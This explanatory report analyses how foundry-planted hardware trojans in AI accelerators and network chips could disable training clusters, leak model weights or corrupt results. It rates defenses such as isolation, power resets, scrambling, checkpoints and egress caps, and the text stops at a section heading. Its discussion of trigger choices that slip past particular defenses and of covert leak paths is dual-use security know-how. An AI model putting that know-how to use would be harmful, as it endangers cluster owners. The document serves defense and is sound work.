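# Which Cluster Defenses Work Against Kill-Switch, Exfiltration and Result-Corruption Trojans in AI Chips

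## What a chip factory could plant in a training cluster

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, made before the chip reaches its buyer. Engineers have worried about hardware trojans since at least the 2000s, because most companies that design advanced chips have them made by a foundry, a factory that fabricates chips for other firms. The designer sends the foundry a finished layout and can only partly check the circuitry of the chips it gets back. The chips used to train large artificial intelligence (AI) models are now made this way too. A foundry, or a single employee there, could alter those chips so that they later stop working, leak what they process or return wrong results.

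Published evidence gives buyers little reason to rely on finding an alteration in chips this advanced before installing them. Much therefore depends on how the buyer builds the cluster, which determines whether an altered chip can receive its signal, whether it can send data outside, and whether anyone compares its results with another chip's.

### The parts of a training cluster

A training cluster is a large group of computers that work on one model together. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, puts the clusters behind the most capable models at hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Those chips are accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which do the bulk of the arithmetic. Each shares a package with stacked memory: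 several memory dies, one on top of another, close enough to the accelerator to supply it at very high speed. (A die is a single piece of silicon.)

Other chips in the cluster support the accelerators. A host processor, which is an ordinary server chip, starts jobs and loads data. Network interface controllers connect each server to the cables, and switches route data between servers. Some clusters also use data processing units, which are network controllers with their own processors. A management controller on each server board turns the machine on and off, installs firmware and reads temperatures. It usually communicates over a separate network.

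The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine what it does. Operators can encrypt weights in storage, but an accelerator needs them unencrypted to do ordinary arithmetic on them.

| Part | Job | Weights in plaintext? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Does the training arithmetic | Yes |
| Stacked memory | Holds weights and intermediate results | Usually |
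| Host processor | Starts jobs, loads data, saves copies of the model | Usually, when those copies pass through it |
| Network interface controller or data processing unit | Sends and receives a server's data | Yes, unless another chip encrypts the data first |
| Switch | Routes data between servers | Yes, unless the sender encrypts the data |
| Management controller | Controls power, firmware and sensors | Not in normal use |
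| Boundary equipment (routers, firewalls) | Passes or blocks traffic to the outside | Only if someone sends weights out unencrypted |

A management controller deserves more suspicion than its row suggests. It rarely handles weights itself, but it controls machines that do, and its network may lead out of the building. IAPS lists the main networks, the management networks and covert channels (paths not built to carry data) as the three ways stolen weights could leave.

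The largest models don't fit on one accelerator, because a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes and an accelerator's memory holds a few hundred gigabytes. Engineers therefore split the model across many accelerators, and the method they use determines how much of it one altered chip could leak. In fully sharded training, each accelerator stores a slice and fetches the other slices layer by layer, so the whole model passes through every chip at every training step. If engineers instead assign each accelerator a fixed part of the model, a chip handles only that part. With either method, the accelerators exchange results at every step and wait for the slowest, so one dead or faulty chip can disturb the whole run.

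An accelerator package may combine several dies, or chiplets, from different factories, so a buyer who trusts the foundry that made the main die still needs to know who made the rest of the package. In *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) warn that a malicious chiplet could steal model weights through the wiring and memory it shares with its neighbours, and that the highly predictable traffic of large language models would help it do so. They call this an unaddressed gap in the research.

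### Triggers, payloads and the three kinds of harm

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) divides a hardware attack into a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that activates the trojan, such as an outside command, a pattern in the data or a counter reaching some value. The payload is what the trojan then does. An elaborate trigger is less likely to go off by accident during testing, but it needs more circuitry, which makes the trojan easier to find under a microscope.

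Security engineers commonly classify harm by whether it destroys availability, confidentiality or integrity. *Accelerators & Security* (Piccolboni, Giri and Carloni, 2022) applies these categories to accelerators. Availability means authorized users can use a resource when they need it, confidentiality means an attacker cannot get at sensitive information, and integrity means nobody can corrupt sensitive data. The paper's threat model excludes hardware trojans, so its safety claims don't apply here, though its definitions do.

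A kill switch attacks availability by stopping chips or slowing them until they are useless. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories, lists delays and computational bottlenecks among the harms attackers may want to inflict on AI systems. Exfiltration attacks confidentiality by sending weights, encryption keys or other secrets to the attacker. Result corruption attacks integrity by making the chip return wrong results while it appears to work. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists nearly the same three attacks: making hardware unusable, transmitting sensitive information out of it, and making it operate abnormally on receipt of a signal.

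### What a foundry-level attacker has and lacks

A foundry-level attacker is someone who can change a chip during fabrication. They alter the patterns the factory uses to print the chips, so the change can reach every copy of a design. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a single person with access to the layout files could swap one small logic block for another, and the ordinary production line would then print the altered chip without anyone else noticing.

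This attacker usually won't know where a given chip will run or have access to it afterwards. The trojan therefore has to contain its own trigger or rely on a signal that somebody can later get into the cluster. It also has to work with software that did not exist when the factory made the chip. But top-end accelerators have few buyers, mostly well known, so a foundry can guess what kind of building its chips will end up in far better than the maker of a general-purpose microcontroller could. It is much harder to guess which model a chip will be training on a particular day two years later.

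An attacker is more dangerous when colluding with others in the supply chain. In a white paper, Rekhi and colleagues rate the threat of trojan insertion from 0 to 10, with 10 for collusion among a chip's designer, its manufacturer and its integrator (the firm that assembles design blocks from several sources). The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, so they consider a corrupt designer the greater danger. They warn that the numbers only rank the threats. They reason that designers know the internals well enough to pick a very rare trigger, while manufacturers must add extra hardware, which makes a trojan easier to detect. The point about manufacturers looks weaker now, because the cell swaps that Dorschel and colleagues describe add no hardware.

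Three other problems resemble a foundry trojan but call for different remedies. Tampering in transit occurs when someone intercepts a shipment after fabrication and alters or replaces the goods. The attacker can choose the victim but has to handle each unit individually, and may target cables or cooling systems as well as chips. Malicious firmware is low-level software that runs on a chip. An owner can check firmware against a signed copy and reinstall a clean version, but no update can remove a trojan circuit. Accidental flaws can do as much damage as a trojan, and an attacker who learns of one can exploit it, but they aren't designed to make thousands of chips fail at once.

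### How feasible is it?

According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, hardware attacks of this kind were a theoretical danger until May 2016, when a University of Michigan team presented a working one in *A2*. The team added an analog trigger to the OR1200, a small open-source processor, and made the chip in a 65-nanometre process. (Nanometre figures name manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean newer, denser ones.) The addition took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area.

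The researchers then tested it on ten chips at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. A program with no special rights could set off the trigger and gain full control of the processor on every chip at every temperature. Five ordinary benchmark programs never set it off. Power measurements would not have revealed it either, because the processor drew roughly 16 to 24 milliwatts while running those programs, and the trigger drew half a microwatt or less in simulation. A conventional digital trojan with the same function would have needed almost a hundred times the area and 91 standard cells, the ready-made logic blocks from which designers assemble chips.

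It is uncertain how far this carries over to an AI accelerator. Yang and colleagues chose the processor and produced its layout themselves, so they knew what each wire did. A foundry receives the layout without labels for the wires, so it would have to reconstruct the logic and find suitable targets by simulation. The team expects this to be possible but did not attempt it from the foundry's side. The OR1200 is also far simpler than any modern server processor or an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors and an unpublished design. A larger design is harder to understand but gives a trojan more places to hide, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

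The trojan in *A2* performs privilege escalation, which means it gives a program rights it should not have. An attacker could use those rights to shut a processor down, read its secrets or alter its results, but only with a program already running on the machine. A foundry trojan that does one of those three things by itself differs somewhat from the one in *A2*, though other researchers have designed trojans specifically for neural-network accelerators.

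### How well does inspection work?

A buyer can test a chip's functions, measure its electrical behaviour or take it apart and photograph it. Functional tests are unlikely to catch a trojan with a very rare trigger, because they probably won't produce the trigger. Photography is more promising because it doesn't depend on the trigger, but the usual method destroys the sample, since the chip is ground or etched away and what remains is imaged with a scanning electron microscope.

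Puschner and colleagues tested this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One team swapped standard cells in four chip designs, and the other tried to find the swaps in microscope images. Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the same images by comparing the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections visible in each cell, and reported both sets of results.

| Process | Swaps found, Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Swaps found, Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
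|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The problem at 28 nanometres is not solved, despite the results in this table, because the original swaps did not exploit the cells that look most alike. Dorschel and colleagues then looked for swaps a careful attacker would choose, and found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library that perform different functions but have via patterns their method cannot tell apart. When they simulated swaps within those pairs, their detector missed them at very high rates. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each and the 65-nanometre library had none, although some of its pairs came close.

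Dorschel and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty in telling 28-nanometre cells apart lies in the cell library itself, not in poor images that a buyer could improve with a better microscope. After they averaged many instances of each cell to remove the noise, the mean similarity between cells with different functions was still 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical, against 0.35 to 0.37 in the older processes. More sensitive imaging, which reveals how the factory treated the silicon, might separate some of the pairs, but they expect the cost to be high for a whole chip.

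The same researchers altered the layout of Ibex, another small open-source processor, to show what an attacker could do with this. Two swaps in the 28-nanometre version were enough to defeat its privilege checks. They never manufactured the altered chip. Their trojan also had no trigger, so it was always on and would have been exposed as soon as any program tried to access something forbidden. A dormant version would take many more swaps, which would give an inspector more chances to find it.

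The designer can partly remedy this by avoiding the nine cell types that make up the confusable pairs, with an overhead of less than 0.05% in area, timing and power in the researchers' 28-nanometre design. An attacker who swaps in one of those cells then leaves a visible mismatch. This makes inspection effective again only against swaps of whole cells. Dorschel and colleagues deliberately restrict their attacker to such swaps, and concede that no practical defense exists against a foundry free to change anything.

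None of these images shows a process newer than 28 nanometres, and factories make today's accelerators on processes several generations newer. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become still harder to tell apart as they shrink. Their prediction is reasonable, but it extrapolates from four libraries, only one of which showed the sharp drop.

If an attacker alters every copy of a design, inspectors could in principle find the trojan by cutting up one well-chosen chip. A foundry that altered only some production batches would compromise fewer chips, but there would be a good chance that the inspectors sampled only clean ones.

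Other defenses try to leave no room for a trojan. *A2* prompted proposals such as *T-TER* (2019), which would route wires so that tampering around the critical ones is evident. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) measured earlier layout defenses against several trojans, including *A2*, and found gaps in their coverage.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant exercise for advanced chips, run on a 7-nanometre technology. Four competing teams, 23 designers in all, hardened chip layouts against a team of three attackers. Even the highly optimized layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. Nobody fabricated or inspected a chip, so the exercise tested prevention and doesn't show how easily a microscope would have detected the Trojans.

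Software that searches design files for trojans has much better reported results. The chiplet review by Knechtel and colleagues cites one detector that scored 99% on a standard measure of accuracy. It also cites an automated attacker that rewrites trojans until they evade a different class of detectors, which works 83% of the time. Searching design files doesn't protect against a foundry, though, because the foundry makes its change after the designer has handed over the file.

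The researchers created all the trojans in these studies themselves. None of the studies documents a foundry trojan in an AI chip that somebody bought and used, so the evidence for the threat comes from demonstrations rather than a publicly confirmed case. Because inspection is weak at advanced processes, the lack of a confirmed case is not strong reassurance, but it does make any estimate of the likelihood of such an attack close to guesswork.

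### Containment, and how to rate a defense

A buyer who cannot rule out a trojan is left with containment, which means keeping the damage within a known bound when a trojan fires, even if nobody detected it beforehand. Containment restricts what the payload needs to do harm. For instance, a leak needs a path out of the cluster, and a wrong result does harm only if the rest of the system accepts it. The cluster's owner may control these conditions without knowing anything about the altered circuit.

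Four ratings describe what a defense does to a given payload.

- It *stops the payload* if it removes something the payload cannot do without, so that the trojan fires and the attacker still fails.
- It *limits the payload* if the attacker gets part of what they wanted and the owner can say in advance how much, such as a number of bits per day or a number of lost servers.
- It *has no effect* if the payload needs nothing that the defense takes away.
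- It *makes the payload worse* if it gives the attacker a new opening. An extra security chip through which all traffic must pass, for example, is one more place from which a kill switch could cut the cluster off.

Each rating applies to one defense against one payload, because the same device can stop one payload and worsen another. A defense that allows some damage is rated "limits" only if its bound on that damage holds against an attacker who knows about the defense. A measure that tends to reduce harm without guaranteeing a bound may be useful in practice, but it does not belong in a containment argument.

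The ratings also apply only if the defense's own hardware is sound. That needs checking each time, because a few foundries make nearly all advanced chips, and the factory that altered the accelerator may also have made the chip meant to protect it.

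## Kill switches that disable a whole fleet

Operators of large clusters routinely replace individual dead chips, so a kill switch does serious damage only if its trigger reaches many chips within a short time and the cluster cannot work without them. An owner can try to keep the trigger from reaching the chips, or can arrange the cluster and its saved data so that training continues after the chips stop.

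### What resembles a kill switch

Some suppliers sell chips that they or the owner can disable remotely. If the supplier discloses the feature, the buyer can test it, refuse it or negotiate contract terms that cover it. Sharma (2026) explains in the newspaper column *'Kill switch'* that suppliers usually build such features from software, firmware or licensing controls that stop a chip from booting or running certain workloads. Sharma adds that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it remotely disabled commercial chips over an export-control violation.

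Ordinary faults, such as a bad firmware update or a cooling failure, can also stop thousands of chips at once. In the first hours the owner may not be able to tell such a fault from an attack, but the steps for restarting the run are much the same either way. The cause matters more afterwards, because a chip with a trojan may stop again.

A trojan could instead imitate wear by making chips a little slower or less reliable each month, and the owner might respond by buying more chips of the same design. Real wear depends on heat, load and hours of use, so an owner who records these can check whether failures correlate with them or with the chip's design and production batch. Slowing even a small share of the chips can slow a whole training run, because accelerators wait for the slowest one at every step. If 1,000 accelerators out of 100,000 drop to half speed, the run drops to about half speed.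 Once engineers find and remove them, the loss falls to 1% of capacity. Measuring each chip's speed helps much less if all the chips slow down together, since none stands out.

### Fleets that stopped in other industries

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on KA-SAT, a network serving customers across Europe. According to Viasat, the network's owner, the attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access appliance and reached the network that managed the modems. From there they sent ordinary management commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, although the modems were not permanently broken.

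In Poland, several trains built by the manufacturer Newag would not start after other companies had serviced them. Security researchers from the group Dragon Sector analysed the trains' control software and presented their results in December 2023. They reported locks tied to the GPS positions of competitors' workshops, to how long a train had stood still and, in one case, to a date. Newag denies installing the locks and has sued the researchers.

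Both cases involve software, so they provide little evidence about whether a foundry could hide a circuit. They do show that a fleet can be disabled in different ways. The KA-SAT attackers needed a live connection to the modems during the attack, whereas the locks Dragon Sector described needed no command.

### Off-switches that people have proposed openly

There is also a public design for an off-switch in AI chips, which Petrie (2025) proposes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* to prevent people from using stolen or smuggled accelerators. Thousands of small security blocks would sit throughout the chip, each controlling a simple but necessary operation such as passing data in one direction or another. A block works only while it has usage allowance left. To get more, it generates a random number, which the chip's owner would probably pass to an authorizer. The authorizer returns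 a digitally signed licence valid only for that number. Without new licences, the allowance falls to zero and the chip stops.

Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. The design exists only on paper and assumes a cooperative chip designer, so it doesn't show that a foundry could insert something similar unnoticed. But it does suggest that the payload would be relatively easy to build. The design uses so many blocks because an owner with physical access might try to bypass them, and an attacker who relies on surprise could probably manage with far fewer.

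An open off-switch also puts honest buyers at risk. Petrie acknowledges that someone who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places. To guard against a malicious manufacturer, the proposal relies on auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips, a kind of inspection that is already difficult at 28 nanometres.

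China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia developed to comply with US export rules, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and unnamed US experts who had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as already mature, neither of which is a finding about the H20's circuitry.

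Nvidia denied the allegation in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, stating that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company argues that a hard-wired control gives attackers a single point to target, and cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. However, Nvidia can vouch only for its own design, so its denial could be honest even if a trojan were added at the foundry. The dispute provides no evidence of such a trojan.

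The US bill most closely connected with the dispute, the Chip Security Act, had not become law by early December 2026. Its House co-sponsor Bill Foster originally planned something close to an off-switch that might have kept chips from booting in restricted countries, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. The bill is milder and postpones measures such as slowing chips down until after a feasibility study, according to CSIS's analysis of the draft, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

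A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that this version requires neither location tracking nor remote shutdown. A later report, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, however, describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to track locations, though it doesn't mention a compulsory off-switch.

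Supporters now hope to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate version contains the act. Congress was still considering the measures on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* reports that Foster also plans a stricter bill for early 2027 that would require a valid licence for a chip to run. This requirement would come close to Petrie's design.

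Location checks don't disable chips, but one common method needs a connection to the outside. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. ynet points out that such a check reveals smuggling only after the fact. These checks are becoming harder for some owners to avoid. Nvidia's location feature began as an optional software update, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require cloud providers outside the US to prove where their chips are, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports. A provider under that rule may find it hard to cut its cluster off from outside networks completely.

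### What can set off a kill switch

A kill switch triggered by an outside command lets the attacker choose when the chips fail, for example in the last weeks of an important training run. The attacker needs a path into the cluster at that time, and the chips must be able to detect the command among everything else they receive.

An attacker can trigger a kill switch without a live connection by putting a pattern into data the cluster will process anyway, such as a web page that ends up in the training data. Building a chip to recognize the pattern is hard, because software converts text into numbers and shuffles the documents before training, and a foundry that finished the chip two years earlier cannot know exactly how. Network chips between the storage and the servers may handle the text in a form closer to the original. Reaching the whole fleet is also hard, since each document goes to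 only a few accelerators at a time. But an altered chip might pass the signal on to others, because accelerators exchange results at every step.

Triggers based on an internal counter or clock need no signal from outside the chip. A counter can measure how long a chip has been running, and one that lasts for years is barely larger than one that lasts for minutes, because each extra bit doubles the wait. But the attacker has to fix the time in the factory, without knowing what the chips will be doing then, and cannot call the attack off later. If the counter measures running time, the chips that customers switched on first will stop first, which warns everyone else. A trigger tied to a calendar date gives no such warning, but it hits every customer at once, possibly including the attacker's own side.

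### Can anyone kill an isolated cluster?

A cluster with no outside connections may still be vulnerable to kill switches. Isolation protects it only if a kill switch needs a command and that command has to arrive over an outside network.

Clusters described as isolated often still have outside links. The accelerators may have no route to the internet while the management controllers do, or a supplier may keep a maintenance link. If the owner closes every such link, live commands cannot reach the cluster. Petrie accepts this too. The proposed off-switch depends on regular licences because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded chips without an internet connection.

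Commands usually need a network to reach the chips, but a drive, a firmware update or a technician's laptop can also carry them. The owner can restrict these and inspect what they contain. Altered chips could also send commands to one another within the cluster, and authenticated links are the relevant defense against that.

Isolating a cluster stops a kill switch that relies on a live command, but has no effect on one triggered by a counter or a pattern in the data. A counter keeps running inside an isolated building. A pattern can arrive in the training data, which the owner has to bring in to use the cluster, and nobody can search the data for a pattern they don't know.

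If chips have a licensing scheme, isolating the cluster can even cause the shutdown. Petrie suggests licences that last for days and can be delivered physically if the network fails. An isolated cluster would always need physical deliveries. A hidden trojan that works the same way is less likely, because it would stop chips for any customer who ran them offline, which would expose it.

### Resetting power and scrambling inputs

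Waksman and Sethumadhavan (2011), in *Silencing Hardware Backdoors*, tried to keep triggers from going off in chips that contain untrusted blocks. To stop triggers that use a timer, they proposed regular power resets. If engineers have run a block for 10 million clock cycles and it behaved correctly, any timer in it must need longer than that. Resetting the block at least every 10 million cycles returns the timer to zero before it finishes. At a billion cycles per second, this means a reset every hundredth of a second. The chip saves whatever the block needs to continue and restores it after the reset.

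This reasoning assumes that a designer planted the trojan, so that tests before fabrication would cover it. A foundry would add its change after those tests, so only tests on finished chips could catch it. A cluster owner could still use the idea on a larger scale. If the owner ran a sample of accelerators for 40 days without interruption and none stopped, cutting the power to every accelerator every 30 days would prevent a running-time counter from finishing, as long as the sample was typical. The cut has to include the standby power that servers supply to some parts. The disruption is modest because training runs already save their progress.

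Resets fail if the count survives a loss of power. Waksman and Sethumadhavan considered this unlikely in most blocks, except in hardware that already includes memory that keeps its contents without power, because adding such memory requires a different design process and would attract attention. Accelerators do include it, in the form of fuses, which are meant to hold settings permanently. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher changed supposedly locked fuses on an Nvidia accelerator die by disturbing its power supply during start-up. The experiment involved no trojan, but it shows that these settings can change long after a chip leaves the factory. One version of Petrie's design also keeps a count in memory that survives a loss of power. An owner therefore cannot assume that turning off an accelerator erases everything stored on it.

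Waksman and Sethumadhavan proposed scrambling data to block triggers that are hidden in it. Another circuit changes the data before it reaches the untrusted block, so the attacker's pattern doesn't arrive intact. This is easy for parts that only store or move data, because they don't compute with it. The circuit combines the data with a changing random number and reverses the operation afterwards. For a 128-bit trigger, the chance that scrambling accidentally produces it is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ for each value.

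Scrambling is harder when the block has to calculate, because the result must still be recoverable. If the block squares numbers, the circuit can multiply *x* by a random number *y* before sending it, then divide the result, *x*²*y*², by *y*² to recover *x*². For triggers that consist of a series of events, the researchers would reorder the events or insert dummy ones. Fifty memory operations have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, so a prearranged order is very unlikely to occur by chance. Their group later built a microcontroller with these defenses, which added less than 8% to its area. The adder was the only part they couldn't protect this way, so they duplicated it.

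These results only partly apply to a training cluster. The researchers trust everyone who handles the design after they add the defenses, but a foundry could alter the scrambling circuit along with the rest of the chip. Defending against a foundry therefore requires doing the scrambling on a different chip. This is practical for switches, which can work with encrypted data.

Accelerators are harder to protect this way. Their main operation, matrix multiplication, allows a trick similar to the one for squares. If one matrix is multiplied by a random invertible matrix *R* and the other by its inverse, the product stays the same, because (*AR*)(*R*⁻¹*B*) = *AB*. But this adds work and rounding errors, and the trick generally fails for the other functions that models apply between multiplications. A trusted processor would have to compute those functions, or the accelerator would receive the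 unscrambled numbers.

### Hiding the date and staggering the start

Resets don't stop a trojan that waits for a calendar date, because the server's software can supply the date again after every restart. An owner could run the cluster on a false date and convert dates in data that enters or leaves it. This is inconvenient, since security certificates and software licences depend on dates, and it doesn't stop a trojan that counts running time instead. Setting the clocks on a few machines several months ahead is less disruptive. If a trojan takes the date from software, those machines should stop first, which would warn the owner.

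Staggered start dates do something similar against kill switches triggered by running-time counters. If the owner switches on the accelerators in ten groups a week apart, the first group stops a week before the second. The owner can use that week to save the model, reset the other groups or move the most important work elsewhere. Staggering gives no warning if the trigger is a date or a pattern, and a foundry that expects staggering can use one of those triggers instead. Staggering therefore doesn't count as a limit on the damage, though it is inexpensive enough to be worth doing.

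| Trigger | Isolation | Power resets | Scrambling by another chip | Withholding the true date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live outside command | Stops it, if every link is closed | No effect | Stops it only if the command arrives in scrambled data | No effect |
| Pattern in ordinary data | No effect | No effect on a pattern that arrives all at once | Stops it in chips that only move or store data | No effect |
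| Running-time counter | No effect | Stops it, unless the count survives power loss | No effect | No effect |
| Calendar date | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it, unless the chip can find out the date another way |

An attacker can choose whichever trigger the buyer's defenses don't cover, or build in two triggers. None of the four defenses blocks a counter that survives power loss or a pattern that reaches an accelerator in unscrambled data, so the owner has to plan for the chips to stop working.

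### Continuing the run afterwards

A training run saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model and everything else needed to continue. If the run saves one every hour, a kill switch destroys at most an hour of work. But the checkpoints are only useful if other hardware can read them. They shouldn't depend on one supplier's file format or a fixed number of accelerators, and their decryption keys must not exist only in the disabled chips. The only convincing test is to load a checkpoint on different hardware before a failure.

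If a run needs *R* more days at full speed and a fraction *f* of the cluster's capacity survives the kill switch, the run will need *R*/*f* days, assuming speed scales linearly with capacity. With 60 days left and 30% of capacity surviving, it takes 60/0.3 = 200 days, or 140 more than planned. This is an approximation. The run could take less time because a smaller cluster loses less time to communication, but if the surviving chips come from another supplier, the software may run poorly on them at first.

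Replacements and reserve capacity change the result considerably. The figures below are for the same run and ignore the time needed to restart it.

| What survives, and what the owner adds | Days to finish |
|---|---|
| 30% survives, nothing added | 200 |
| Nothing survives, full replacement after 90 days | 150 |
| 30% survives, reserve worth 20% of the original capacity after 10 days | 124 |
| 30% survives, full replacement after 90 days | 123 |

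If a kill switch disables the whole fleet, a reserve with one fifth of the fleet's capacity that is ready within ten days is worth about as much as a complete replacement after three months. The reserve could be an older cluster or capacity contracted from another operator, as long as its chips don't contain the same trojan.

Spare chips of the same design give weaker protection. If the trojan triggers after a set amount of running time, spares that have never been switched on should last as long as the originals did, but if it triggers on a set date, the spares become useless on the same day as the originals.

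All of these figures assume that the surviving accelerators can still exchange data. Many clusters use a single model of network switch, at least within one layer of the network. If that model contains a kill switch, triggering it can prevent accelerators of every make from training together, even though none of them is damaged. When a cluster gets half its accelerators from each of two suppliers, a trojan that disables one supplier's accelerators halves the capacity, so 60 days of work takes 120. A trojan that disables the common switch leaves separate servers that can no longer work together on one large AI model.

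Such an outage may be shorter, however, because a cluster has far fewer switches than accelerators. If the owner can install a different switch model within 21 days, the run finishes after 81 days. To do that, the owner needs either a stock of replacement switches with a tested configuration or a second network that already uses them. Without either, the accelerators sit idle until a supplier delivers enough switches of another design.

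## Exfiltration of weights and other secrets

A kill switch becomes obvious when it fires, but a trojan that steals data works best if the cluster keeps running normally. The trojan needs access to the secret in plaintext, a way to encode it in something the chip sends, stores or emits, and a path from there to the attacker.

An owner can do little about the first need. In fully sharded training, one altered chip among 100,000 may be enough because the whole model passes through it. Buying from more suppliers can therefore raise the risk of theft, since any one of them could provide the altered chip. If each accelerator handles only a fixed part of the model, the attacker needs an altered chip for every part, but an attacker at the foundry may have altered every chip.

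A single accelerator cannot store a copy of a very large model, so the trojan would have to pass the weights on a little at a time. The weights change at every training step, so a slow leak would mix values from different steps. This mixing probably spoils the copy early in a run, but it matters less near the end, when the changes are usually small, and not at all once training has finished.

The owner has most control over the path. A trojan that reads every weight but has no way out steals nothing.

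| Path | How data could leave | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | In packets sent outside, or hidden in permitted ones | Isolation or an egress cap |
| Management network | In sensor readings, logs or maintenance traffic | Isolation or an egress cap |
| Permitted outputs | In the choice of words in a model's responses | Output checks |
| Removed hardware | In a drive, card or chip that later leaves the building | Destruction of retired parts |
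| Physical emissions | As radio waves or fluctuations in power use | Shielding and power filtering |

### Closing the network paths

A trojan in a network chip is well placed to steal weights and other secrets. An accelerator usually has no direct route to the internet, but a network interface controller can create packets itself. The controller can also read much of what the accelerators exchange, unless another chip encrypts the traffic first and keeps the keys from the controller.

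Complete isolation stops exfiltration of both weights and keys over networks. It works better against exfiltration than against kill switches, because stolen data has to leave the building, while a counter can trigger a shutdown without any outside signal. The owner can still bring in training data over a one-way link, which has a transmitter on the outside and only a receiver on the inside.

Trojans can also leak secrets through the management network, which is easy to overlook because its traffic looks harmless. Suppose 100,000 accelerators each report their temperature once a second to a monitoring service outside the building, and a trojan controls one bit of each reading. Together they leak 100,000 bits per second, or about 100 gigabytes in three months, and nobody would notice anything odd in one chip's readings. Keeping the readings inside the building prevents this leak, and sending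 out only a short daily summary reduces it. Remote location checks also need replies from the chips, and even a short reply can carry part of a key.

### How an egress cap works

Many clusters have to send data out. An egress cap is a hardware limit on how many bits per second can leave a protected part of the cluster. It counts all outgoing data, so it doesn't have to recognize what is stolen. The cap must keep working when the chips behind it misbehave, so it matters who made the device that enforces it.

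The shortest time in which an attacker can steal something is

time to steal = compressed size in bits ÷ leak rate in bits per second.

A model with one trillion one-byte weights takes up 8 trillion bits. An attacker sending the weights out at 1 Mbit/s would need about 93 days, or about 9 days if the attacker can compress them tenfold.

| What the attacker takes | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 10 kbit/s |
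|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion one-byte weights | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 25 years |
| The same weights, compressed tenfold | 13 minutes | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| A 256-bit encryption key | Under a microsecond | About a quarter of a millisecond | 26 milliseconds |

These times assume that the attacker uses the link's full capacity and that nobody notices. A cap therefore sets a strict limit on how fast weights can be stolen in bulk, even if the theft is never detected, but it has no useful effect on the theft of a key.

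The right limit depends on how long the model will be worth stealing. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, 2025) point out that if a leak takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. To make the theft take two years even if the thief compresses the weights tenfold, the owner of the trillion-weight model needs a cap of about 12,700 bits per second. That is around 260 words of plain text per second, which is plenty for a research team's summaries but far too little for a popular chatbot.

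An owner can easily overestimate the protection, for three reasons. First, the total leak rate is the sum of the rates at every exit. If ten clusters hold the same model behind separate 1 Mbit/s caps, altered chips in each could leak a different tenth, and the theft would take 9 days instead of 93, even without compression. Second, the timing of packets can carry information that a simple bit counter misses. The device can prevent this by sending blocks of a fixed size at fixed intervals, with filler when there is nothing to send. Third, the attacker only needs to steal what they don't already have. If the model is a lightly modified version of one with public weights, the differences may be much smaller than the full model.

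### How far weights compress

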